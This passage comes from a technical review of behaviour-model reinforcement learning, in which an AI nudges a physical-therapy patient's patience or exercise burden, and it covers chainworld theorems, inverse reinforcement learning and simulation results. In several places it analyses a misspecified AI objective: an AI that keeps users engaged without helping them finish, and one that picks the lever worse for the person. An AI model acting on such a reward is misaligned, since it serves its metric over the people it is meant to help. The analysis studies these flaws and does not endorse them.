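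Closer to the goal, the AI would again do best to help the person finish. Its best policy is therefore to intervene on two separate stretches of this line, so the theorem needs a further condition to hold. One sufficient condition is that people never lose progress, as in the worked example. In the paper's simulations, the small penalty for every uneventful step has a similar effect, because the penalties add up if the AI keeps someone on the line indefinitely. A designer who left out this penalty as a minor detail could get an AI that merely keeps its users from quitting.

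### The converse

Nofshin and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any three-window policy there is a chainworld for which that policy is best. Finding one requires a person with the right threshold under each of the AI's actions.

The construction lets every session succeed and sets the reward for quitting and the penalty for losing progress to zero. Quitting is then worth nothing, so the person acts whenever the goal's discounted reward exceeds the discounted burden. With a burden of −1 and a γ of 0.5, the person acts from one step away if the goal reward is more than 2, from two steps if it is more than 6, from three if it is more than 14 and from four if it is more than 30. With a goal reward of 10, the person therefore starts acting two steps from the goal, and with a reward of 20, three steps away. A suitable reward can produce any threshold. The sizes of the two levers set the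 thresholds under intervention in the same way.

The published proof also sets the chance of quitting to zero, so the AI loses nothing by staying silent and might never intervene. The proof is easy to repair by using any positive chance instead, which doesn't change the person's behaviour because quitting has no reward in this construction.

The converse matters because it means the AI can choose the right interventions without an accurate model of the person. If the best policy for a real person has three windows, some chainworld leads to the same policy, however different the person's actual decision problem is. The AI still has to find the right chainworld from the person's behaviour, and the theorem does not show how to do that.

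### When two people are equivalent for the AI

Nofshin and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Two human MDPs are *AI equivalent* if the AI's best policy is the same for both. As the two may have different states and actions, the definition includes a function f that translates the states of one into states of the other, and a function g_s that translates the actions available in state s. Equivalence then means that

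π*_AI([s, a]) = π̂*_AI([f(s), g_s(a)])

for every state s and previous action a, where π*_AI is the AI's best policy for one person and π̂*_AI is its best policy for the other. An AI could then plan for the simpler person, look up the translated state and send the same intervention to the more complicated one.

Several existing methods for replacing a large MDP with a smaller one require a closer match. *Bisimulation* merges states only if they have the same rewards and lead to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. A *homomorphism* also allows actions to be relabelled but still preserves rewards and transition probabilities. Some forms of state abstraction require only that the optimal values agree.

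Bisimulation is strict because it requires rewards to match. Suppose we double every reward in the worked example, so that the goal is worth 20, a session −2 and quitting 2, and also double the effect of the burden lever. The person behaves exactly as before in every state and under every intervention, and the AI should do exactly the same for them. Under bisimulation, they would still count as a different person.

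Two people can be AI equivalent even if they behave differently. For example, one person might exercise every day without prompting and recover, while another skips every day and quits, whatever the AI does. The AI's best policy is to send nothing to either of them, so they are AI equivalent.

### Richer models of the person

The definition is useful only if it covers models of people that are more realistic than a chainworld. Nofshin and colleagues prove equivalence for four kinds of model.

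**Monotonic chainworlds.** Here the parameters may vary along the line, as long as the advantage of pursuing the goal over giving up never shrinks as the person gets closer. For example, people might become less likely to quit as they near recovery. Nofshin and colleagues connect this to the goal-gradient hypothesis in psychology, the idea that motivation increases as people get closer to a goal. Such a person still has a single threshold under each intervention, so the argument for three windows also holds here.

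The condition excludes some ordinary kinds of therapy. Suppose the exercises at s_3 in the worked example are much more painful, with a burden of −8. The value of pursuit is then −4 at s_2 and −6 at s_3, so the person's motivation falls as they approach the difficult phase. A summary in the paper lists "Params. fixed across states" among the assumptions that an AI can drop without loss, but the proof covers only changes that do not shrink the advantage of pursuit.

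**Progress worlds.** Recovery may have several dimensions, such as joint strength and the ability to do everyday tasks. A chainworld can still represent it if any two states that are equally far from the goal are also equally far from disengagement. Suppose strength and ability each have four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and the person quits only when both are at 0. The sixteen combinations then reduce to seven, because only the sum of the two levels matters. If some people could also quit when their strength was high but their ability was low, the sum would no longer be enough.

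In these models, a person quits only after losing all their progress. The same feature made it worthwhile for the AI to keep someone partway along the line. The equivalence therefore lets the AI plan on a chain but does not ensure that the plan has three windows.

**Multi-chain worlds.** People also quit because of pain, boredom or lack of time. A multi-chain world has one chain for progress and a separate chain for each of these reasons, and the person quits on reaching the end of any of the latter. In their main text, Nofshin and colleagues present an equivalence to a chainworld only for disengagement chains of length 2, in which a single move takes the person from being unaffected to quitting. The separate chances of quitting then combine into one. If pain and boredom each have a 5 percent chance of making the person quit on a skipped day, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about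 10 percent, and a chainworld with p_d ≈ 0.1 gives the same result.

The result does not apply to pain or boredom that builds up over several weeks, which needs a longer chain. The proof also assumes that people move along the disengagement chains only when they skip. Nofshin and colleagues give re-injury as an example of a sudden reason to quit, but in their model a patient can be re-injured only on a day without exercise.

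An appendix covers one deterministic case of gradual fatigue, in which the person has a single fatigue chain and can take a rest day. The proof counts a rest day as a step towards the goal, just like a session. This is reasonable for someone too tired to complete the remaining sessions without a rest. But a rest brings someone with energy to spare no closer to the goal, and the proof's own translation into a chainworld does not move them forward either. The claimed equivalence therefore does not hold for every state.

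**Negative-effect worlds.** A message may backfire, for instance by making the exercises feel more like a chore. The person's threshold then moves closer to the goal. The AI should never send such a message, so its best policy is the same as if the message had no effect, and it can model the person with a chainworld whose lever has size zero. This equivalence assumes the AI already knows that the message backfires. If it has to find out by trying, a message does very little harm to someone it doesn't affect, but it may lead someone it backfires on to skip a day of exercise.

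Only the results on monotonic chainworlds and negative effects use the looser definition. For progress worlds and multi-chain worlds, Nofshin and colleagues show that the rewards and transition probabilities match those of a chainworld after translation, then prove that the AI's policies must match too. Those cases would also count as equivalent under the older, stricter definitions.

### Comparing tasks instead of people

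Before developing AI equivalence, which compares people, the same group had compared tasks. *Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) keeps a task's states, actions and rewards fixed and varies two traits of the person, their discount factor γ and their confidence that an action will have its intended result. It plots the resulting behaviour on a square *behaviour map*, with γ on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Each region contains all the people who would behave the same way.

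This approach treats two tasks as equivalent if their maps show the same number of behaviours and the boundaries in one map can be continuously stretched to match those in the other. For the tasks they studied, Ankile and colleagues could check this by counting how often behaviour changes along each edge of the square. In a version of the chain, behaviour changes once along the bottom edge, once along the top, and never along the sides. The same is true of a task in which a simulated diner has to walk past two doughnut shops to reach healthier food. In both tasks, changing γ seems more likely than changing confidence to affect what a new user does, so an app with no other information about the user should try γ first.

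This advice is rough, because stretching a map removes information that matters for choosing a lever. For example, a vertical boundary and a heavily slanted one belong to the same class, but with the slanted one, greater confidence would change the behaviour of many people with a middling γ.

In another class of tasks, raising γ can move a person toward an option and then away from it. Ankile and colleagues describe a choice between a short, costly route to a goal and a longer route that is free, and compare it to choosing between in-person and virtual therapy. Suppose in-person therapy costs 2 today and heals the shoulder in two steps, virtual therapy is free and takes six steps, and a healed shoulder is worth 10. At a γ of 0.2, the person chooses virtual therapy because the cost outweighs a reward they barely value. At 0.7, they choose in-person therapy because it brings the reward much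 sooner. At 0.95, they return to virtual therapy because the wait now matters little and they save the cost. An AI trying to get this person into in-person therapy could therefore raise γ too far. That cannot happen in the worked example, where every increase in γ makes the person at least as willing to exercise.

### Whose reward the policy maximises

All of these results concern policies that are best for the AI. When Nofshin and colleagues write that an AI can plan with a chainworld without losing performance, they mean that the AI earns as much of its own reward as it would with the true model. The results don't establish whether the person is better off, and the worked example shows that the answer can depend on how one measures it.

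At s_1 the AI raises γ to 0.8 and the person starts exercising. With a γ of 0.8, exercising is worth 1.14 and giving up is worth 0.29, so the person gains from the intervention. With their original γ of 0.5, exercising is worth −1.25 and giving up is worth 0.09, so they lose. The framework treats the low γ as a fault because the person has said that they want to recover, but the mathematics doesn't determine which discount factor should be used to judge the result.

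Because the AI's reward leaves out the person's burden, the AI may also choose the lever that is worse for the person. At s_2, either lever gets the person to do the session. They do it at the full burden of −1 after an intervention on γ, but at −0.5 after an intervention on burden, which leaves them half a unit better off by any γ. Even so, if intervening on burden reduced the AI's reward slightly more than intervening on γ, the AI would always intervene on γ.

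If a designer added the person's burden to the AI's reward, the best policy might no longer have the same three windows. At s_3 and s_4, the person exercises without help, but a badge could still be worth sending because it would make the session less unpleasant.

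## Inference: what behaviour reveals about a person's parameters

In the worked example, the person had a γ of 0.5 and a goal reward of 10. The AI in BMRL is not given these numbers and has to infer both, mostly from a record of when the person exercised or skipped. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because it starts from behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. Economists study the same problem as dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and describes a difficulty they share: several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

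This ambiguity matters most when someone wants to predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied too little for economists to learn the effect of a cut from past sales, so they estimated buyers' preferences and simulated the cut. Similarly, if an app has never sent a certain person a message about the distant future, that person's past behaviour doesn't directly show how they would respond to one.

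### Two people who behave alike

The person in the worked example is impatient. A second person on the same chain has the same burden of −1 and the same reward of 1 for quitting. This person is fairly patient, with a γ of 0.8, but values the goal at only 4.

For the patient person, pursuing the goal is worth 2.20 at s_4, 0.76 at s_3 and −0.39 at s_2, and giving up is worth 0.29. They therefore exercise at s_3 and s_4 and skip everywhere else, as the impatient person does. Watching the two people for longer would not help the AI tell them apart, because a single number, the threshold, describes a person's policy in a chainworld, and here two unknown numbers determine that threshold.

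The two people need different help at s_2. In the table, the first number in each cell is the value of pursuing the goal and the second is the value of giving up.

| Intervention at s_2 | Impatient person (γ = 0.5, goal 10) | Patient person (γ = 0.8, goal 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 against 0.09 (skip) | −0.39 against 0.29 (skip) |
| γ raised by 0.15 | 0.67 against 0.16 (act) | 0.58 against 0.66 (skip) |
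| Burden halved | 0.38 against 0.09 (act) | 0.83 against 0.29 (act) |

Raising the patient person's γ to 0.95 makes the goal more attractive, but also the eventual reward for quitting. They would exercise at s_2 only if their γ were above about 0.985. If an AI mistook them for an impatient person and sent its message about the future, they would still skip the session and might quit that day. The mistake also matters morally, because the AI would be treating their modest interest in the goal as short-sightedness.

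At s_2, the AI could avoid the risk of a skipped day by reducing the burden, which works for both people. But it would not learn which person it was dealing with, and it would need to know that at s_1. There, raising γ to 0.8 gets the impatient person to exercise, while neither raising γ to 0.95 nor halving the burden gets the patient one to exercise. The AI could distinguish the two by sending a message about the future at s_2, but the person might then skip a day.

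### Behaviour maps

Ankile and colleagues' maps, which plot behaviour against γ and confidence, also show in advance how much an observer could learn from a given task. Each point on a map comes from solving the MDP of a person with that γ and confidence p. The person assigns probability p to an action's intended result and divides the remaining 1 − p equally among the other possible results. Policies that differ only in unimportant ways count as one behaviour, so skipping every Monday is the same as skipping every Tuesday.

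Someone's behaviour reveals which region of the map they are in, but not where in that region. If a nearly vertical boundary divides the map, an observer can tell people with a low γ from people with a high γ, but learns almost nothing about their confidence.

Nofshin cites this work for the point that a short-sighted person and a person who sees little reward in the goal will both avoid it. Each map holds the rewards fixed, however, so what it shows directly is that an observer can confuse γ with confidence. To see the confusion between γ and the goal's reward, we can put the goal's reward on the vertical axis instead. On the chain above, the people who exercise only at s_3 and s_4 then form a band that slopes downwards:

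| γ | Goal rewards that produce this behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14.9 to 53.0 |
| 0.50 | 6.4 to 14.7 |
| 0.65 | 4.3 to 8.1 |
| 0.80 | 3.3 to 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 to 4.1 |

Ankile and colleagues treat an intervention as a move across the map. Moving the impatient person from 0.5 to 0.65 takes them out of the band, because their goal reward of 10 is above the band's upper limit at 0.65, which is 8.1. But moving the patient person from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves them inside it, because their goal reward of 4 is just below the upper limit of 4.1 at 0.95.

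Ankile and colleagues sorted eight tasks into three types by comparing the edges of their maps. They call the simple representative of each type an atomic world. The chain belongs to the same type as the *Big-Small* world, in which the person chooses between a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. The choice between in-person and virtual therapy belongs to the *Wall* world type.

In the *Cliff* world, a fast route risks disaster and a slower route is safer. Choosing the intensity of physical therapy is similar, since harder exercises speed up recovery but may reinjure the patient. The boundary on this map cuts off the bottom-right corner, where people are far-sighted but unsure of themselves. Among far-sighted people, an app could therefore learn something about confidence from the choice of intensity that it might not learn from attendance.

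The three types come from a small set of tasks that researchers commonly use, and Ankile and colleagues expect there to be others.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

Inferring a person's preferences jointly with their biases goes back to *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). Earlier researchers had allowed for false beliefs but usually treated other departures from the best plan as random noise. Evans and colleagues argue that this leads to wrong conclusions when people err systematically. For example, if someone smokes every day but wishes they could quit, an algorithm might conclude that they simply like smoking.

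Their main example is a walker in a small grid of streets who is looking for lunch. The walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. This is a poor plan whichever place the walker prefers, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the starting point. Hyperbolic discounting can explain it. From a distance the café seems better, but outside the shop the doughnuts are almost immediate and their value rises sharply. The explanation works only if the walker values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

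This walker is *naive*, meaning they do not foresee changing their mind. A *sophisticated* walker with similar preferences expects that they would give in at the shop, so they take a longer route that avoids it.

The algorithm assigns probabilities to many possible walkers, who differ in their preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, discount parameter k, level of noise, and whether they foresee temptation. By Bayes' rule, each walker's probability given the observed route is proportional to their prior probability times the probability that they would take that route. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts on two days out of three and on the other day took the long way round to the café. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

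Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people about the same three days, and 27 of them (54 percent) thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to an even split. The walker is imaginary and has no real preferences to check the answer against, so agreement with human judges shows only that the algorithm draws the same inferences as onlookers. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

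Another of their experiments is closer to the problem an app has with a new user, because people saw a single walk and knew nothing else about the walker. They often explained the walk by a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer shop was open, or by a preference for one shop over another. They gave both kinds of explanation more often than temptation, and the algorithm also ranked both higher.

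### What unlimited data would leave open

The walkers choose with some noise, so they usually but not always take the better option. This noise can help an observer estimate how strongly someone prefers exercising in each state. For example, exercising on 90 percent of days at s_4 and 60 percent at s_3 suggests a stronger preference at s_4. A perfect planner would always take the better option, which would hide this difference.

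Even so, unlimited data of this kind would not settle the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for exponential discounters whose γ and transition probabilities the observer already knows. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × Φ(s′)

The person's behaviour stays the same, so no record of it can distinguish the two rewards. This change is called *potential shaping*.

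For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and Φ is 2 at s_3 and 0 everywhere else. A person with the new rewards receives 1 less for reaching s_3 and 2 more at the next step. Discounted by one step, the 2 is worth 1, so the two changes cancel. If an AI then raises γ to 0.8, the 2 is worth 1.6, and reaching s_3 is worth 0.6 more to this person than to someone with the original rewards. Two people who behaved identically before can therefore respond differently to the same message.

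*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to other forms of discounting, including hyperbolic. In its example, a person receives a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising at the next step, and 30 for enjoying the results one step later. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership seems worthwhile. Once the person has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home.

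The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this conflict. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. A *resolute* person, in Skalse and Abate's term, keeps to the original plan and exercises. To an observer, the sophisticated person looks just like someone who has no interest in getting fit.

Skalse and Abate then prove that an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts generally cannot use that person's behaviour to predict what they would do under a different discount function. Whatever the person's true rewards, some other rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly but lead to different behaviour under the second function. This holds in nearly every environment where an episode must end within a fixed number of steps, provided that the two functions give different weights to a reward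 one step away. For functions that differ only at longer delays, they prove that the problem arises in at least one environment. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 are such a pair, because both give a reward one step away a weight of one half.

The result poses a difficulty for BMRL because an AI has to predict behaviour under a different discount factor before it raises γ. It does not apply directly to the chainworld, since a person there can stay in one state indefinitely. The theorem also allows any reward function, whereas a chainworld has only a few reward parameters, which rules out many of the alternatives. But the AI in BMRL has a harder task than the theorem's observer, who already knows the person's discount function.

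Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study a case where several people share rewards but have different discount factors, and the observer knows neither. They show that if people choose noisily and the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits everyone's behaviour or exactly one does (apart from an added constant), and that one may be wrong. A perfect fit therefore doesn't prove that the inferred rewards and discount factors are right. In their experiments with more than two people, however, only a small set of discount factors allowed any fit.

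Patients are unlikely to share the same rewards, and the two people on the chain do not. But observing one person with and without a message about the future comes close to meeting Yao and colleagues' assumption of shared rewards, because in BMRL the message changes γ and not the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which behaviour under two known discount factors in the same environment is enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. An app would still have to find out the person's usual γ and how much the message changed it.

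### Choosing where to observe

Another remedy is to observe the person in more than one environment, but only some environments help. In the chain, if we halve the burden of every session, both the impatient and the patient person start exercising at s_2, and if we double it, both exercise only at s_4, so neither change tells them apart. If we triple it, the impatient person still exercises at s_4, where pursuing the goal is worth 2 to them, but the patient person stops, because pursuing the goal there is worth only 0.2 to them and giving up is worth 0.29.

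*AMBER* (Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that generates informative environments of this kind. Nofshin describes it as the way to deal with a large search over what to show the user. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), AMBER maximises the entropy of behaviour, a measure of how uncertain that behaviour is. Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to the person being patient or impatient. If the burden is halved or doubled, the AI can already predict what the person will do, so the entropy is zero. If the burden is tripled, the two outcomes at s_4 are equally likely, so the entropy is one bit and a single observation shows which one the person is.

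*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) selects the environment where the current estimate of the rewards is likely to perform worst. Villin and colleagues instead first go through all the available environments in turn, then choose whichever should add the most information. They tested this on sets of 100 random mazes with simulated agents. Without the first phase, their method learned as much from 20 demonstrations as it would have from 100 in mazes taken in turn. It often chose mazes where the agent could not reach any goal. The agent moved at random in these, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach.

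These methods were designed to learn rewards, whereas BMRL also needs the discount factor, γ. Villin and colleagues assume that they know how noisy the agent's choices are, and their agents act for a fixed number of steps without discounting. In health care, no clinician would triple the difficulty of someone's shoulder exercises to find out how patient they are. An app could use a harmless game instead, but it would have to assume that people discount points in a game as they discount the use of their shoulder.

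### Asking about money

Questionnaires avoid part of the problem by specifying the rewards. Psychologists measure discounting with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, whose 27 items each offer a smaller sum today or a larger sum after a delay. Someone who is indifferent between 50 dollars today and 80 dollars in 30 days values the later sum at 80/(1 + 30k) = 50, so their k is 0.02. Each item has such an indifference value, and a person's answers place their k between the values at which they switch from waiting to taking the smaller sum.

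One question of this type would distinguish the two people on the chain. Suppose the AI offered each of them 6 units now or 10 units one step later. The impatient person would take the 6, because the delayed 10 are worth 5 to them. The patient person would wait, because the delayed 10 are worth 8 to them. If the AI also knew that the patient person exercises only at s_3 and s_4, it could infer that their goal reward is between 3.3 and 5.3.

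The questionnaire gives a value of k, but most of BMRL uses γ, and no single γ matches a k of 0.02 per day. The equivalent daily γ is about 0.980 for a delay of one day and about 0.994 for a delay of a year. The questionnaire also cannot directly show the preference reversal that distinguishes hyperbolic discounters, because one of its options is always immediate. A hyperbolic discounter may take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow but prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30.

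The calculation also assumes that people discount money as they discount pain and recovery, and that 80 dollars is worth 1.6 times as much to them as 50. Even if both assumptions hold, the questionnaire measures only one of the parameters an app might change. It does not measure how unpleasant someone finds the exercises or whether they believe the exercises will work.

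## Simulations: when the person differs from the AI's model

An AI that infers someone's parameters from a few weeks of behaviour will get some of them wrong, and the person may not fit a chainworld at all. Nofshin and colleagues used simulated people to measure how much such errors worsen the AI's results. Because they had designed the simulated people, they could change one feature at a time and compare the AI's results with the best possible ones.

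### Two hundred simulated people

Each experiment had 200 trials, each with one person whose parameters were drawn at random. The burden of a session lay between −1 and −0.2, the goal reward between 5 and 15, γ between 0.01 and 0.99, and the chance of quitting on a skipped day between 0.1 and 0.5. Every session brought progress. For everyone, one lever raised γ by 0.3 and the other reduced the burden by 0.4. The AI started without any of these numbers.

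Each simulated person went through 15 episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the person reaches the goal or quits. A simulated person who quits in the first episode starts again in the second, but in the shoulder example quitting is final. If a patient quits in the first episode, the app has only that episode to learn from, whereas the main robustness results come from the sixth.

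To model the person, the AI drew sets of chainworld parameters at random, calculated how probable the person's recorded behaviour would be under each set, and kept the set that made this behaviour most probable. It then planned its interventions as if that set were correct.

Nofshin and colleagues compared this AI with five others. The first used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each intervention in each state, without any model of the person. The second counted how often each intervention had led from one state to another, treated those frequencies as the true probabilities, and planned with them. The third always raised γ, the fourth always reduced the burden, and the fifth intervened at random. The researchers also ran an *oracle*, an AI that knows the person's true parameters, to show the best achievable result.

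When the simulated people really were chainworld agents, the AI that assumed a chainworld reached the oracle's level in the fewest episodes. Q-learning needed at least 100 episodes to do better than random interventions. This is unsurprising because the AI's model had the right form and the AI drew its guesses from ranges that contained all the true values. But the result shows that the AI can learn the eleven parameters well enough from a handful of episodes, even though different parameters can produce the same behaviour.

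In a second test, Nofshin and colleagues simulated people whose progress had two dimensions, represented as a position on a grid. These people were equivalent to chainworlds in the sense of the earlier theorems. On an eight-by-five grid, an AI that plans on the grid has 160 states to learn about (the person's last move counts as part of the state), compared with eleven parameters for the chainworld. As the grids grew, the AI that counted transitions did no better than random interventions, even after 15 episodes, and worse than the two AIs that always used the same lever. The AI with the chainworld still learned fastest.

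### Twelve ways to be wrong

The harder tests used simulated people whom no theorem covers. In nine of them, the person was modelled as a chainworld, but one parameter changed at random at every step, as it might with someone's mood. At the mild level, a reward could move by up to 0.5 in either direction, and a probability or γ by up to 0.1. At the strong level, the limits were 2.5 and 0.5. Three other tests changed how the person chose or what the AI knew about their progress.

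The table gives the AI's average reward in the sixth episode for seven of the twelve tests. The rewards are negative mainly because the AI loses 50 whenever someone quits.

| How the person differs from the model | Mild: chainworld AI | Mild: best other AI | Strong: chainworld AI | Strong: best other AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward varies | −5.53 | −14.76 | −6.90 | −14.66 |
| γ varies | −7.75 | −15.83 | −20.70 | −21.19 |
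| Chance of progress varies | −5.82 | −15.24 | −19.38 | −17.85 |
| Person often picks the worse action | −7.23 | −16.01 | −24.27 | −23.39 |
| Burden varies | −14.47 | −14.43 | −35.96 | −33.43 |
| AI misjudges distance to disengagement | −10.11 | −15.62 | −27.27 | −24.52 |
| AI misjudges distance to the goal | −21.18 | −15.62 | −35.80 | −24.52 |

Most of these averages have a margin of error of two to four points, so the small gaps mean little. The comparison is also demanding, because "best other AI" means whichever of the five did best in that test, and a designer would not know in advance which one that would be.

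With mild variation in γ, the chainworld AI scored about eight points more than its best competitor. If quitting accounted for the whole gap, about one fewer person in every six would quit. The lead disappeared with strong variation, as one would expect. A person whose γ averages 0.5 and varies by up to 0.5 may be almost completely short-sighted one day and almost completely far-sighted the next, which leaves no stable trait for the AI to learn.

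At the mild level, the chainworld AI did best in ten of the twelve tests according to the paper's figures, although its text gives nine. At the strong level, it did best in seven, two of them narrowly. Nofshin and colleagues point out that in all but one of the tests it lost, its result was within the margin of error of the best competitor's. This doesn't show that the two did equally well, because margins this wide could hide a difference of several points.

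### Burden and distance

The chainworld AI had no advantage when burden varied, and at the strong level every method did badly, including the oracle. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that an app should take particular care to model burden, for example by recording the person's mood. The advice is sensible, but the test exaggerates the case for it because all the rewards varied by the same absolute amount, although their usual sizes are very different. For mid-range values, a change of 0.5 is 5 percent of a goal reward of 10 but 83 percent of a burden of 0.6. At the strong level, the same person could find exercising very pleasant on one day and five times as unpleasant as usual on another. A fairer test would have varied each reward by the same percentage.

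The chainworld AI failed most clearly when its model had the wrong distance from the person to the goal. The person again moved on an eight-by-five grid, but the goal was one square (mild) or four squares (strong) away from where the AI's chain placed it. The AI lost to its best competitor by about six points in the mild case and eleven in the strong one. When its model had the right distance to the goal but the wrong distance to disengagement, the AI won clearly in the mild case and lost by less than three points in the strong one.

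Nofshin and colleagues infer that a designer who cannot measure everything should measure progress towards the goal first. In a chainworld, the AI's interventions depend on which side of a threshold the person is on, so if it overestimates how close they are to the goal, it may stop helping just before they need it. An app that counts completed sessions could easily make this mistake with a patient whose joint is healing slowly. The researchers also gave the AI the rule for turning someone's condition into a place on the chain. They suggest that an expert could supply this rule in physical therapy, but in other cases the AI would have to learn it along with the parameters.

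The AI's model could correctly represent people who often pick the worse action, so the test with them is less of a mismatch than it appears. These people follow a *softmax* rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/ε), where ε is the noise level. If exercising is worth 0.1 more than skipping, the person exercises on about 88 percent of days at the mild level (ε = 0.05) and about 62 percent at the strong level (ε = 0.2). The AI's model included ε as a setting, and the range from which the AI drew its guesses covered both levels. The AI still lost its lead when people's choices became erratic.

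Each test changed only one thing. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study combinations, although a real patient might have changeable moods, make erratic choices and have a joint whose strength the app cannot measure.

### The people left out

The averages exclude everyone whom even the oracle could not get to the goal. Nofshin and colleagues explain that this reduces noise and preserves the ranking of the methods, and their appendix gives an example with everyone included. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means the results do not show what share of people an app could help.

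The excluded people include some of those BMRL seems designed for. Someone with a γ of 0.05, a burden of −1 and a goal reward of 5 is within the ranges the researchers sampled. Raising this person's γ to 0.35 makes them exercise when they are one session from the goal, but not two. Reducing the burden to −0.6 does not make them exercise at all. If they start at the bottom of the chain, they will quit under any AI, so the averages leave them out while including people who would finish without help.

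### People who discount hyperbolically

All of these simulated people discounted exponentially, as did the AI's model of them. Psychologists have repeatedly found that a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kt), fits people's choices better. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) therefore asked what happens when the person discounts hyperbolically but the AI assumes they discount exponentially.

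*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses a result by Peter Sozou to explain how the two kinds of discounting are closely related. Suppose someone discounts a future reward because something might prevent them from receiving it. If this risk is constant and they know how large it is, the chance that the reward survives falls by the same proportion at every step, which gives exponential discounting. If the risk is constant but they don't know its size, each step that passes safely is evidence that the risk is small, so their discounting becomes less steep over time.

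The curve is exactly hyperbolic if the person's uncertainty about the *hazard rate*, the rate at which rewards are lost, follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance that the reward survives for t steps, averaged over the possible hazard rates, is then 1/(1 + kt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives a formula for how quickly the person's estimate of the hazard rate falls. In this case, the expected rate after t steps is k/(1 + kt). With k = 1, it falls from 1 to 1/4 in three steps.

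Hyperbolic discounting makes planning much harder because the Bellman equation requires the same γ at every step, and a hyperbolic discounter has no constant γ. Fedus and colleagues get around this by having an AI solve the problem for many values of γ and average the results. This works because a person with k = 1 values a future reward exactly as much as exponential discounters would on average if their γs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Other values of k require different weights in the average.

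Fedus and colleagues prove that this works for a fixed plan. Moore and colleagues instead average the value that each member of the crowd gets from their own best plan. Those plans may differ, and no single person could follow them all, so the average generally only approximates the value of any one plan. Calculating it also takes a lot of computation, so Moore and colleagues looked for a single γ to use instead.

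### Missed and needless interventions

This model differs slightly from the chainworld. The person can end up at a goal worth 1 or at a *distractor*, a smaller reward that is usually closer, such as an evening of television. The AI's only intervention is to make the person more far-sighted for one step.

Moore and colleagues compare an AI that assumes exponential discounting with one that models the person correctly. The first AI makes a *false negative* when it does not intervene but the correct AI would, and a *false positive* when it intervenes but the correct AI would not. Among the values of γ that cause no false negatives, they look for one that causes the fewest false positives.

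Suppose the distractor is x steps away and has a reward of r, and the goal is y steps away, where y is larger than x. Moore and colleagues treat a reward one step away as immediate, so the person takes the distractor if

r / (1 + k(x − 1)) ≥ 1 / (1 + k(y − 1))

An AI that assumes exponential discounting predicts that they will take it if r ≥ γ^(y−x). To avoid missing anyone, the AI must predict the distractor whenever the person would really choose it, which requires

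γ^(y−x) ≤ (1 + k(x − 1)) / (1 + k(y − 1))

The largest γ that satisfies this condition depends on both distances, which an app may not know. The condition is strictest when the distractor is one step away and the goal is two, because a hyperbolic curve falls most steeply over the first step. With x = 1 and y = 2, it becomes

γ_safe = 1 / (1 + k)

This value also satisfies the condition at every other pair of distances. An AI that uses γ_safe discounts every step as heavily as the person discounts the first, so it always underestimates how much the person cares about a distant goal.

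An older way to approximate a hyperbolic discounter is to treat the hazard rate as known and equal to its mean, k. The matching discount factor is exp(−k), the chance of surviving one step at that mean rate. This is always lower than γ_safe, the average chance of surviving one step, because low hazard rates raise that average by more than high ones reduce it.

A person with k = 1 is one step from a distractor and four steps from a goal. The goal is worth 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 to this person. An AI with γ_safe = 0.5 calculates that value as 0.5³ = 0.125, and an AI that uses exp(−1), or about 0.37, instead of 0.5 calculates about 0.05.

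| Reward of the distractor | What the person does without help | AI with γ_safe | AI with exp(−k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Takes the distractor | Intervenes, as it should | Intervenes, as it should |
| 0.2 | Goes for the goal | Intervenes needlessly | Intervenes needlessly |
| 0.1 | Goes for the goal | Does nothing, as it should | Intervenes needlessly |

A γ that is too high causes the opposite error. At 0.7, the AI calculates that the goal is worth 0.34 to the person. If the distractor is worth 0.3, the AI expects them to go for the goal and does nothing, but the person takes the distractor. If the AI knew both distances, it could use a γ of 0.63, which gives the goal its true value of 0.25, and make no mistakes in this case.

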